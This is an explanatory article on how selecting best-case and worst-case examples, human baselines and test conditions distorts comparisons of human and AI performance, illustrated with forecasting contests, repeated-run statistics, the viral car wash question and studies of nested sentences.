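# Best-case and worst-case examples in comparisons of human and AI performance

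## How selection creates a gap between people and AI

A comparison of human and AI performance measures people and an artificial intelligence (AI) system on the same task. Researchers use such comparisons to measure progress, and policy-makers use them to judge which work AI might take over. The human baseline is the people's measured results, which serve as the standard for the AI system. It represents a larger group, called the reference population, such as adults in general, licensed physicians, or the maintainers of a single software project.

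Human and AI performance both vary. People differ in skill, and the same person does better on some days than on others. Most current AI systems rest on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and generate answers piece by piece, usually with some randomness at each step. The same system can therefore get different results on two attempts at the same task. Results also vary from task to task. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested AI systems on simulated office work such as refunds and insurance claims. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of attempts at retail tasks and 8% of attempts at auto insurance tasks.

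The claim "AI matches humans" compares two distributions of performance, and a pair of examples shows only one point from each. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that a single human average also loses information, because it hides the best and worst performers and the differences between subgroups. They attribute some of the contradictions in headlines about AI and people to the mix of tasks in each benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) and to the sample of people behind the human score.

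### Four choices

The choice of tasks, runs, people or conditions can bias a comparison between people and AI. Forecasting is a useful example because AI systems and people have been competing at it since 2024, and the organisers still disagree about who is ahead.

ForecastBench, one of these contests, asks for probabilities on yes-or-no questions about future events. It scores them by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over questions. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In 2025 its organisers, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, scored 0.081 and the best AI model scored 0.101. Over the previous year the median forecast of the general public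 had dropped from second place to 22nd, with several AI models now above it. Whether the leading models had overtaken people therefore depended on which people they were compared with. For claims about general ability, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a third group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

A claim about "forecasting" also assumes a task distribution, meaning which tasks the claim covers and how often each kind occurs. ForecastBench gives equal weight to questions that a program generates from data series, such as inflation rates, and to questions from prediction markets and similar platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on data-series questions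 in a preliminary table. On market questions, an AI system had only just ranked above them for the first time. Good Judgment, a company that supplies clients with superforecasters' predictions, pointed out in *Not So Fast* that some of the "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, could equally well come from a database. Its clients bring it novel geopolitical problems with little data. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison, but it is right that a different mix of questions could produce a different ranking.

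The choice of results on the AI side matters just as much. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that in a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of the top ten AI bots finished 0.26 points per question behind ten professional forecasters, a difference that chance could easily explain. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind. Four of the ten professionals individually outranked every bot. Someone could cite this one contest to claim that AI has drawn level with professionals, that it trails them badly, or that the best people still win.

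Selection also happens among the runs of a single system when someone reports the best result out of k attempts ("best of k") instead of a typical one. To interpret such a result, a reader needs to know how many attempts, tasks or people the example was chosen from, but this number is often missing. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), published scores for AI agents too often rest on one run per task, and papers too rarely give the number of runs.

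The fourth choice is the conditions under which people and AI are tested. In forecasting, the conditions for both groups are open to criticism. The superforecasters' answers on ForecastBench date from July 2024. According to Good Judgment, they worked largely alone and updated their forecasts very little, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts. Some AI models received the current market price in the prompt. The forecasts of GPT-4.5, the best model in the 2025 ranking, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

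*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much test conditions alone affect comparisons between people and AI on questions about pictures. The study recruited 153 people and took its questions from ten benchmarks for vision-language models, which are AI systems that accept images as well as text. In the hardest condition, participants saw the picture for 80 milliseconds, which is long enough to get the gist but generally too short for an eye movement, and read the question only afterwards. In the easiest, they read the question first and then looked at the picture for as long as they liked. Each question had two answer options, and people got 66.9% right in the hardest condition and 81.0% in the easiest. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the human score from the hardest condition and six beat the score from the easiest, with the same model answers used in both comparisons.

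A reader of a benchmark report can rarely tell which kind of human score it contains. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports introducing benchmarks of this type. Fifty-two had no human baseline, only one mentioned a time limit for people, and only one gave the screen resolution. They note that poor documentation does not prove the studies were poor. Still, it leaves some large discrepancies unexplained. On V*, a benchmark about fine detail in high-resolution images, the published human accuracy is 98.95%. The HumanVQA participants reached 60.6% on a sample of its questions in the easiest condition, though they used a fixed-size display without zoom.

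A matched comparison addresses these problems by giving people and AI the same tasks, information, tools, number of attempts and grading, or by stating and justifying any differences. The conditions for AI include elicitation, which means the prompting, tools and computing budget used to bring out a system's best work.

### Two typical pairings

In public arguments, people tend to combine the four choices in two ways. They compare either the worst AI result with an idealised expert, or the best AI result with an average person or a capable person working under a handicap.

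Critics of AI mostly use worst-case examples. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel collected some in *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs* (The Intrinsic Perspective, 2022). The psychologist Gary Marcus had drawn attention to image generators that drew an astronaut riding a horse when asked for a horse riding an astronaut. One of them, DALL-E 2, produced the right picture once the request mentioned a horse on the shoulders of an astronaut. Hoel argues that a silly answer reveals something about a person because people think before they answer and usually give only one, whereas an AI system can produce ten in a few seconds. Observers then report "only a 30% success rate" when they could just as fairly report at least one good answer in under five seconds.

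That argument works for someone who wants a picture and can pick the best of ten, but it is much weaker for someone who needs a correct insurance decision and has no quick way to recognise one. Hoel's argument about the human side of the comparison is stronger. The human raters for BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from that period, could search the internet and spent between 30 minutes and two hours a day on the tasks over several weeks. The AI models answered almost at once and, as far as Hoel knew, without internet access.

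In 2013 the philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation", which *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains as assessing nonhuman performance "against an inflated conception of human competence". For example, someone might demand near-perfect grammar from a language model while excusing people's slips. The excuse relies on distinguishing performance (what someone did on one occasion) from competence (what they can do under suitable conditions). Millière and Rathkopf note in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) that researchers rarely extend this distinction to AI.

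AI companies and enthusiasts lean towards the second pairing. According to *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review, a company's announcement of a new system almost always includes benchmark scores, usually from benchmarks on which the system beats its competitors. Companies and the media then cite such scores as evidence that AI surpasses people. One example is a claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that ChatGPT is a better diagnostician than most doctors in the world. *Jagged Intelligence* criticizes such claims for relying on benchmarks without extended assessment in real settings. The second pairing also includes showcases, which are single successes published to show what an AI system can do.

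People don't always make lopsided comparisons to gain an advantage. In *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, Jason Collins (2024) describes a habit that leads to them. Benchmarks compare AI with actual people, but when the discussion turns to whether AI should replace people, the comparison is with an ideal person, such as a skilled physician with an excellent bedside manner, rather than with the mixture of skill and empathy that patients really meet.

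Collins's example is a 2023 study by John Ayers and colleagues. They took 195 exchanges from a Reddit forum where physicians answer the public's medical questions, and put the same questions to ChatGPT 3.5. Independent raters judged 78% of the chatbot's answers good or very good, against 22% of the physicians' answers. For empathy, the figures were 45% and 5%. One physician told a worried questioner to stop googling. Collins downloaded the answers and found that the physicians' averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211.

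Whether this was a fair test depends on the claim. The forum's physicians are the right standard for people who would otherwise ask a forum, since that is who would answer them. They are a weak standard for claims about physicians in general, because a brief reply to a stranger online is a poor sample of what a physician does in a consultation. Collins concluded from the example that AI does not always have to be great to be better, which is easy to overlook when the human in the comparison is imaginary.

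### Best against worst when there is no difference

A short calculation shows how large a gap selection alone can produce. Suppose that people's scores and an AI system's scores follow the same normal distribution, or bell curve. Someone draws ten results at random from each side and publishes only the best from one side and the worst from the other. The natural unit for the gap between them is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their mean.

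Write Φ(x) for the probability that a single result falls below x, and φ(x) for the height of the bell curve at x. The best of n independent results falls below x only if all n do, which has probability Φ(x)^n. Differentiating gives the density of the best result, and averaging x over that density gives its expected value:

E(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

This is a special case of the formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022), which covers every rank from best to worst. For n = 10, the integral is about 1.54, so the best of ten results is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, the worst is on average the same distance below it. Comparing one group's best result with the other's worst therefore shows an average gap of about 3.1 standard deviations, even if the two groups don't differ.

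On an exam with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, the two published scores would be about 85, which beats roughly 94% of all results, and 55, which beats roughly 6%. Which side looks better depends only on whose best result was published.

| Results drawn from each side | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
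| 5 | 1.16 | 2.33 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.08 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.73 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.02 |

The gap grows fastest over the first few draws. Five draws are enough to produce a gap of more than two standard deviations, so nobody needs to search through thousands of answers to find a striking pair.

Selection can also reverse a real difference. If the AI system outperforms people by one standard deviation on average, its worst result out of ten is still about 0.54 standard deviations below the human mean, while the best of ten human results is 1.54 above it. People then appear to lead by about 2.1 standard deviations.

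Comparing the best AI result with the best human result is misleading unless both are chosen from the same number of attempts. If AI and human scores follow the same normal distribution, the best of 20 AI results will be about 0.7 standard deviations higher, on average, than the best of five human results. The same effect can favour people. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret research experiments, had at least two experts attempt each task and used the best human attempt as the expert baseline. With two equally good experts and normally distributed scores, that baseline is on average 0.56 standard deviations above either expert's mean score. An AI system as good as the experts would therefore tend to appear somewhat worse on a single run.

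Real scores are rarely exactly normal. Many have a floor and a ceiling, and an AI system with a few bizarre failures has a longer lower tail than a normal distribution. The figures in the table would change for such scores, but the expected best result is still higher than the expected worst whenever results vary. Measures that compare whole distributions avoid the gap created by selecting the best and worst results.

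### Repeated runs

Many tasks have no score, only success or failure. Let p be the probability that a system succeeds in one run, and suppose for the moment that runs are independent, so that the outcome of one does not affect the chances of the next. A run fails with probability 1−p, and all k runs fail with probability (1−p)^k. The chance of at least one success in k runs is therefore

1 − (1−p)^k

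and the chance that all k runs succeed is

p^k

AI researchers call the first quantity pass@k and the second pass^k.

A system that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of at least one success in ten runs, so its maker will probably have something to show. A critic who runs a system that succeeds nine times in ten has the same 65% chance of finding at least one failure in ten runs. Readers who see only the published example from each system could easily think the first is better. At Hoel's 30% success rate, the chance of at least one good answer in ten is 97%, and the chance that all ten are good is about six in a million.

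Evaluators don't know p, so they must estimate pass@k from a record of runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an unbiased estimate, which is the share of all possible groups of k runs from the record that contain at least one success. Two successes in 20 runs give an estimate of 76% for k = 10. Substituting the observed rate of 0.1 for p in the formula gives 65%, and this method underestimates pass@k on average.

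The assumption that runs are independent often fails, usually because tasks differ in difficulty. For example, a system might always solve half of the tasks in a test and never solve the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, so the formulas predict that it will succeed at least once in ten runs on 99.9% of tasks, and in all ten runs on 0.1%. The true figure is 50% in both cases, because repeating a task always gives the same result.

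*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves the general rule that when runs share a hidden condition that shifts their chance of success, such as the difficulty of the task or the wording of a common prompt, the all-succeed rate is higher than p^k and the at-least-one rate is lower than 1 − (1−p)^k. This is because p^k and (1−p)^k are convex functions of p (their curves bend upwards), so averaging them over easy and hard tasks gives a higher value than applying them to the average task. People's attempts are not independent either, since a person who has failed a puzzle once remembers it the second time.

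The office-work test by Li and colleagues shows the size of the effect. Each AI system attempted each of the 507 tasks 20 times, using a fresh copy of the database each time so that one attempt could not affect the next. Qwen3.8-27B, a model with publicly available parameters, succeeded in 51.7% of its attempts. It completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once and 10.9% of them all 20 times. Any of these three figures could be reported as the share of office tasks that the model "can do". If every attempt had independently had a 51.7% chance of success, the model would have been expected to complete practically all the tasks at least once and only about two in a million all 20 times.

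The results for Claude Opus 5, the strongest system in the test, depart from the formula even further. It succeeded in 66.5% of attempts. If attempts were independent, it would have succeeded 20 times out of 20 on about 0.03% of tasks, but it did so on 47.5%. Someone looking for a failure could have repeated any of those tasks 20 times without seeing one, and would have found one faster by switching to a different task.

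## The car wash question, a failure chosen because models fail it

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon asked four AI chat assistants a question that began "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away" and ended "Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking. The car has to be at the car wash, so the sensible answer is to drive. According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, most reactions on social media came either from sceptics, who took the answers as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent, or from defenders of AI, who blamed the question for being unclear.

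The question became famous because assistants got it wrong. Few people post the everyday questions that assistants answer correctly, so nobody knows how many such questions people had tried before this one produced four wrong answers. The post showed that the mistake happens, but not how common such mistakes are or whether people avoid them.

### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

Four days after the post, Opper, a company that sells infrastructure for running AI models, published a larger test. Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, describes the set-up. The models received no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's message). They had to choose between "drive" and "walk" and to write down their reasoning. On a single run, 42 of the 53 chose "walk". Wunderlich then ran every model ten more times, with these results:

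| Correct answers in ten runs | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
| 8 | 2 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
| 7 | 1 | GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, all Llama and Mistral models |

Opper has an interest in the outcome, because its article recommends supplying models with better context and the company sells features for doing that. But it also released the data from every run, and the failure is easy to reproduce.

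The share of correct answers hardly changed with repetition, from 11 of 53 (21%) on the single run to 106 of 530 (20%) over the ten. Wunderlich writes that the results "got worse", but this reflects a stricter standard, which required a model to be right all ten times instead of once. Both counts give every model equal weight. Twelve of the 53 models came from OpenAI, including small or older ones such as GPT-5-nano and GPT-4o, so the share of models that fail is a poor estimate of how often a typical user would get the wrong answer.

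Correct answers didn't always come from correct reasoning. Sonar and Sonar Pro, two models from the search company Perplexity, answered "drive" on the first run, but their stated reason was that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. Over the next ten runs, Sonar gave the same reason but answered "walk" every time.

Many readers had objected that people would fail the question too. To test this, Opper worked with Rapidata, a company that collects human judgments online, to ask 10,000 people the question with the same two options. Of these, 71.5% chose "drive", fewer than Wunderlich had expected.

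According to the article, the human success rate of 71.5% was higher than that of 48 of the 53 models, but its own results put the number at 46. Seven models scored above 71.5%, five with ten correct answers and two with eight. The figure of 48 seems to come from subtracting only the five perfect models. Ten runs also don't cleanly separate the other models from people. A model with a true success rate of 71.5% would get eight or more right about 42% of the time. GPT-5 got seven out of ten, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93%.

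Wunderlich also concludes that GPT-5 answered "about as reliably as the average human". The two percentages are similar, but they measure different kinds of variation. GPT-5's 70% comes from asking one system the same question repeatedly, while the 71.5% comes from asking many people once each. The poll result could mean that 71.5% of respondents would always say "drive" and the rest would always say "walk". It could also mean that each respondent has a 71.5% chance of being right on a given day, in which case only 3.5% would be right ten times in a row (0.715^10). The poll supports comparing GPT-5's next answer with that of a randomly chosen respondent, but it doesn't show how consistent any person is.

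### Careless respondents or an unclear question

The human score might be too low because respondents had no reason to think. Wunderlich describes them as people "given two buttons and no time to think", and the article gives no details of pay, recruitment or attention checks. For a rough comparison, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, paid trained raters $35 an hour to judge 100 everyday scenarios in which an unstated requirement rules out the tempting option. The raters chose the workable option 96.5% of the time, though this figure is somewhat inflated because the study kept only scenarios on which raters largely agreed.

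Suppose that attentive people would also get 96.5% on the car wash question. If careless respondents pressed a button at random, 54% of the 10,000 would have had to be careless to bring the score down to 71.5%. If they instead saw "50 meters" and pressed "walk", 26% would have been enough. The second explanation is more plausible, and it would mean that people made the same mistake as the models for much the same reason. The 71.5% can support a claim about what people do when they answer quickly, but it is too low a baseline for people who are paying attention, by an unknown amount.

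The objection that the question is unclear has some basis. The wording doesn't specify where the car is, and someone might walk over to check the queue or buy supplies. The list of scenarios that Li and colleagues discarded includes the identifier A1-001, which belonged to a car wash question in their earlier set. The only recorded reason is that it failed validation after one rewrite, which could mean that raters disagreed or that the wording was awkward.

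If models were interpreting the question as one about a car already at the car wash, however, their answers should look different from the ones they give. In Opper's test the wrong answers nearly all argued that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. The distance also changes the answer when it shouldn't. Li and colleagues took seven models with publicly available parameters and varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. At each distance d they computed

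s(d) = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to each word as its answer. The score is positive when the model prefers walking. A model that treated the car's presence as a strict requirement would have a negative score at every distance. As a control, the researchers asked about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it is near.

In all seven models, the car wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee shop curve (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97) but was shifted towards driving by a roughly constant amount. Even the smallest average shift, 2.0, divides the odds of "walk" by about seven. So the purpose of the trip did influence the models, but in six of the seven the short distance outweighed it, and they switched to "drive" only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Polls by Opper show the same pattern in a wider group of models. *I want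 to wash my car. The car wash is 50 yards* records 31 of 48 votes for walking, and *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 8,500 meters* records 44 of 46 for driving, although the car has to be there in both cases.

### From 0% to 100% with a different prompt

Telling the model where the car is tests the ambiguity objection directly. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the distance set at 100 metres and 20 runs for each version of the prompt. Without a system prompt, the model never recommended driving, and a prompt that cast it as an expert adviser made no difference. Adding a profile of the user, with the car parked in her driveway at home, raised the share of runs recommending driving to 30%, so missing information explains only a small part of the failure.

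Jo got a much better result by telling the adviser version of the model to set out the situation, task, action and result in turn, a scheme job applicants use to structure interview answers. The score rose from 0% to 85%. In all 17 successful runs the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three failures as getting the person there. Combining the scheme with the profile gave 95%, and adding further background gave 100%. With 20 runs, the differences between 85%, 95% and 100% could easily be chance, but the rise from 0% to 85% couldn't.

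Jo had become interested in the question because InterviewMate, an interview-coaching product whose prompt contained the same scheme, had answered it correctly. The follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), undercut the idea that the scheme explained this success. On the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, the short prompt with the scheme succeeded in all 100 runs. Inside the product's actual prompt, which had grown to over 60 lines, the same scheme scored 0% with one user profile and 30% with another. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics" for pushing the model to answer before it reasons. One response opened with "Short answer: Walk" but ended by recommending the car. The explanation is plausible, but Jo didn't test it by removing those instructions one at a time.

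The two studies show how much elicitation matters, since a critic could accurately report the 0% and an enthusiast the 100%. Neither study shows that the scheme makes a model reason better about requirements in general, because a prompt can also raise the score by making the model favour driving whatever the question. To detect that, a tester has to ask a second question in which the car isn't needed, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card.

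### Other questions of the same kind

Li and colleagues built their 100 scenarios around such pairs, whose two versions differ by a few words at most. For instance, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. The researchers ran each version seven times on each of ten models, as they stood in July 2026. When the requirement applied, the models chose the workable option in 80% to 100% of runs. When it didn't apply, they still chose the more cautious option in 12% to 39% of runs, compared with 10% for the human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on the first kind of question but was needlessly cautious in 18% of runs on the second. It ranked fourth on the paired test, though it would have ranked first on a test containing only trick questions.

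The car wash question also belongs to an unusually hard type, scenarios where some object has to be at the destination. The ten models together got 73% of these right, against 92% to 100% for the other types of requirement. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. The failure therefore extends beyond one viral question, but mostly to similar questions. Someone who generalised from the car wash question to all practical advice would expect far more errors than the models make.

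Models did much worse on a benchmark from July 2026. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 1,145 requests that contain an impossible step, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, surrounded by distracting numbers. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the impossibility and declined to go along with it 54.8% of the time. The worst, MiniMax-M2.7, did so 8.8% of the time.

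These percentages reflect how the researchers chose the items. They tried each candidate on a strong model from a pool of four, kept those that the model failed, and rewrote those it solved to make the trap harder to see. All four models in the pool are among the 12 in the results. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is designed to expose weaknesses and can't estimate how often the failure occurs in everyday use. They tested no people, so the results don't show how many of the traps would catch a human reader. The benchmark can compare models on hard cases, and it is informative that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 came first and second even though the selection worked against both.

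Wu and colleagues also argue that models have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. They took cases in which a model had noticed the problem but carried out the request anyway, and asked again about the fact without the surrounding task. Four models then answered correctly more than 90% of the time. This is good evidence for those cases, but weaker evidence for answers in which a model never noticed the problem, because the experiment didn't include them.

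### How newer models do

Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, told the company's magazine that the car wash question would no longer work because models had learned it from the internet. A later, undated poll of 35 models, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car. The Car Wash Is 50 Meters*, doesn't support this. Twenty-two models recommended walking and 12 recommended driving. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "walk", while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, answered "drive". Grok 4, which had been right ten times out of ten in February, now also answered "walk". Each model answered only once and in its own words, so such changes could come from chance or from the different format.

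Sonar Pro did recognise the question. Its answer cited web pages about "the car wash test" and explained why other models fail it. A correct answer found by looking up the puzzle is not evidence that a model would notice the same problem in a new puzzle.

Chris Hay, another IBM scientist, offered an explanation that fits the poll better. He said the models that fail are mostly small or have "thinking" (extended reasoning before the answer) switched off. The poll included two Grok models, each in a reasoning and a non-reasoning version. Both models answered "drive" with reasoning and "walk" without it.

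The wording of the question also affects the answer. Opper's *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50m away* offered a choice between walking and "take my car", and all six models chose the car. One of them, GPT-5.4, had recommended walking in the 35-model poll. The new wording mentions the car in one of the options, which makes it hard to miss that the car has to be at the car wash. There appear to be no published results on the original question for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable, the leading model families of late 2026, so a claim that "AI" still fails it needs to name the model and the date.

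### Why one wrong answer is so persuasive

People judge AI systems partly by rules that work for other people. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these rules in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They showed participants whether a person or a model had answered one question correctly, and asked whether the same person or model would get another question right. They collected about 19,000 such judgments across 79 tasks and found that people generalise in consistent ways, but much less accurately about models than about people. Participants changed their minds more after a model's wrong answer than after a right one. When mistakes had serious consequences, larger models could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them, because their good answers had made people too confident about how they would do on other questions.

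In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) find that people assume tasks that are easy or hard for humans are also easy or hard for AI. They therefore treat a failure on an easy task, or a success on a hard one, as especially revealing about an AI's overall ability. In laboratory experiments, this assumption distorted participants' beliefs and could lead to poor decisions about whether to use AI. In a field experiment with a parenting-advice chatbot, people lost trust after answers that were no less useful than others but less like what a person would have said.

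The car wash question is close to an ideal trigger for this habit. The reasoning takes a person a single step, so a friend who walked to the car wash would seem likely to be confused about other things too. For models, the question is a poor guide to overall ability. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, was right ten times out of ten in Opper's test, while the far more capable GPT-5.2 was wrong every time. Of the seven models in the distance experiment, only GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving at 100 metres, and it had the lowest score of 14 models on Li and colleagues' wider set of trick questions. Even for people, the inference is weaker than it feels, since 28.5% of Rapidata's respondents also chose "walk" and can presumably handle everyday tasks.

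Samuel Bowman, a language-technology researcher, warned against this kind of claim in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022). He argued that researchers who want to counter hype often describe AI systems as weaker than they are. This makes them less credible when they warn about present harms, such as biased screening of job applications, and leaves society less prepared for more capable systems. He criticised the habit of citing old models' failures as if they were current. His main example was a 2017 experiment in which adding a misleading sentence to a passage caused reading-comprehension systems to give wrong answers. Papers kept citing it as evidence about the technology in general after newer models had become much better at the same test.

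The same applies to Opper's February results. The finding that 42 of 53 leading models fail will remain true of those models on that day, but it will become less informative about the models people use. Bowman's argument doesn't require anyone to play down a failure that persists, and it would also be a mistake to declare the problem solved without testing current models.

A failure that recurs across runs, wordings and related questions is evidence of how a system behaves by default. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommends walking in 20 out of 20 runs, bad luck can't explain the result, and users will get that answer unless they change the prompt. The failure is weaker evidence about the model's competence, because it corrected itself in 19 of those runs when Jo asked how the car would get washed, although that question nearly gave away the answer. Users can get such a correction only if they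 notice that something is wrong. That is easy with a car wash, but harder when a model recommends the cheaper of two copy shops and the user doesn't know that shop can't certify documents.

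## Nested sentences, where people were trained and models were not

On the car wash question, a different prompt could move a model from 0% to 100%, while the people in the comparison answered without preparation. In an older dispute about grammar, studies from 2020 and 2021 found that language models failed on clauses nested inside other clauses and that people did better, but the people had practised for the test and the models hadn't. When the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen also gave a model some preparation, it outperformed the people.

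### Two nouns waiting for their verbs

One example sentence is "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red." The outer noun, "keys", needs the plural verb "are", and the inner noun, "man", needs the singular verb "holds". A reader has to remember "keys" while working out the clause in the middle. The task is hardest when the surrounding nouns differ in number from the inner one, as they would if "cabinet" became "cabinets".

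To test a language model, researchers give it the sentence up to the verb and compare the probabilities it assigns to "holds" and "hold". The model is right if it assigns "holds" the higher probability, and random guessing would be right half the time.

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, tested an Italian-language LSTM, a type of model that reads a sentence word by word and carries a running memory forward. They had found that only a few of the model's 1,300 units could keep track of whether a noun was singular or plural across a long gap. They reasoned that once the outer noun occupied those units, the model would lose track of the inner one. As predicted, the model chose the wrong form of the inner verb more often than the right one when one noun was singular and the other plural, and a phrase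 like "near the cabinet" separated the inner noun from its verb.

The researchers then tested 61 Italian-speaking psychology students, who had to spot errors in sentences shown one word at a time, at half a second per word. Like the model, the students made more mistakes on the inner verb than on the outer one. On the hardest sentences they stayed above chance, which the model did not, but only marginally (p = 0.028).

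The group next tested GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that uses the same Transformer design as most later language models, in English. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021), the largest of four GPT-2 models made almost no errors on short sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are red". When the inner clause was three words longer, all four models did worse than chance on the inner verb in one condition, where the inner noun was singular and the other two were plural. A score below chance means that the models were systematically matching the verb to the wrong noun rather than guessing. The English study tested no people, so the "Unlike Humans" in its title is based on the Italian experiment.

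### A few examples for the model

Lakretz and colleagues considered whether their comparison was fair. They noted that the Italian model had learned from about 80 million words, more than children hear in their first three years, and that long nested sentences are rare both in that text and in everyday language. These points address what the model and the students had learned beforehand, but not the test conditions. The students received instructions and did 40 practice sentences at the start of each of two sessions. The practice covered every sentence type in the experiment. They then judged 540 test sentences and saw "Bravo!" or "Peccato..." ("Too bad...") after each answer. The model received only the beginning of a sentence, with nothing to indicate that this was a grammar test.

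Lampinen's paper, *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, tried to make up for this difference. According to *Language Models as Models of Language*, Lampinen showed Chinchilla, a Transformer model from 2022, several example sentences before each test sentence. Chinchilla did better than the students even in the hardest conditions. Millière and Rathkopf add that, with such prompts, models also handled deeper nesting than the people had faced.

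Lampinen also reanalysed the students' answers. The students seem to have performed near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure, even after completing the practice block. Their above-chance average therefore depended a good deal on later trials, after they had received feedback on many sentences.

| Tested | Preparation | Inner verb in the hardest sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 61 students | Instructions, practice, feedback after every answer | Marginally above chance overall, near chance on the first few |
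| Italian LSTM model | None | Below chance |
| Four GPT-2 models | None | Below chance |
| GPT-3 | None | No better than chance |
| Chinchilla | Several example sentences before each test sentence | Better than the students |

All of these models are old, so the table doesn't show what current ones can do. Chinchilla is also newer and larger than GPT-2, so it may have succeeded for reasons other than the prompt. Size is an unlikely explanation, because GPT-3 has more parameters than Chinchilla and still failed without examples. But GPT-3 and Chinchilla differ in other ways, and the cleanest test is to compare the same model with and without the prompt.

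Besides differing in practice, the students and models in the original studies did different tasks. The students looked for errors in complete sentences, while the models chose between two verb forms. The students' error rate counted only the violations they missed, so students who were quicker to call sentences wrong would score better. Someone who pressed "incorrect" for 60% of sentences without reading them would catch 60% of the errors. Lakretz and colleagues reported false alarms separately, so readers can check for this bias, but when a result is marginal, even a small bias could change the conclusion.

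### Performance and competence

Nested sentences are a standard reason linguists distinguish competence from performance. "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" obeys the rules of English, but most people can't make sense of it. Linguists usually explain this by saying that speakers' grammar allows the sentence but their memory is too limited to apply that grammar. Linguists were therefore already excusing human failures on nested sentences when the first studies treated similar failures by models as a lack of ability.

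For the Italian model, evidence beyond the scores supported that interpretation. Lakretz and colleagues had identified the units involved and predicted from them where the model would fail. They had no such account for GPT-2, and they acknowledged in their 2021 paper that how Transformers process grammar was poorly understood. A change in test conditions was therefore much more likely to undermine their conclusion about Transformers.

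In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued for "species-fair" comparisons between people and machines. A machine's failure might reflect a deep difference from people or a superficial obstacle in the test. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* summarises Firestone's remedy as putting human-like limits on machines, putting machine-like limits on humans, and fitting the task to the person or machine doing it.

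All three approaches can be applied to nested sentences. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) cites an experiment that reproduced human behaviour on nested sentences by degrading a model's record of the preceding words. Limiting people like the models would mean removing their practice and feedback, and Lampinen came close to that by examining the students' first trials. Lampinen's prompt fits the task to the model by providing examples from which it can learn the format, since it can't listen to an experimenter's explanation.

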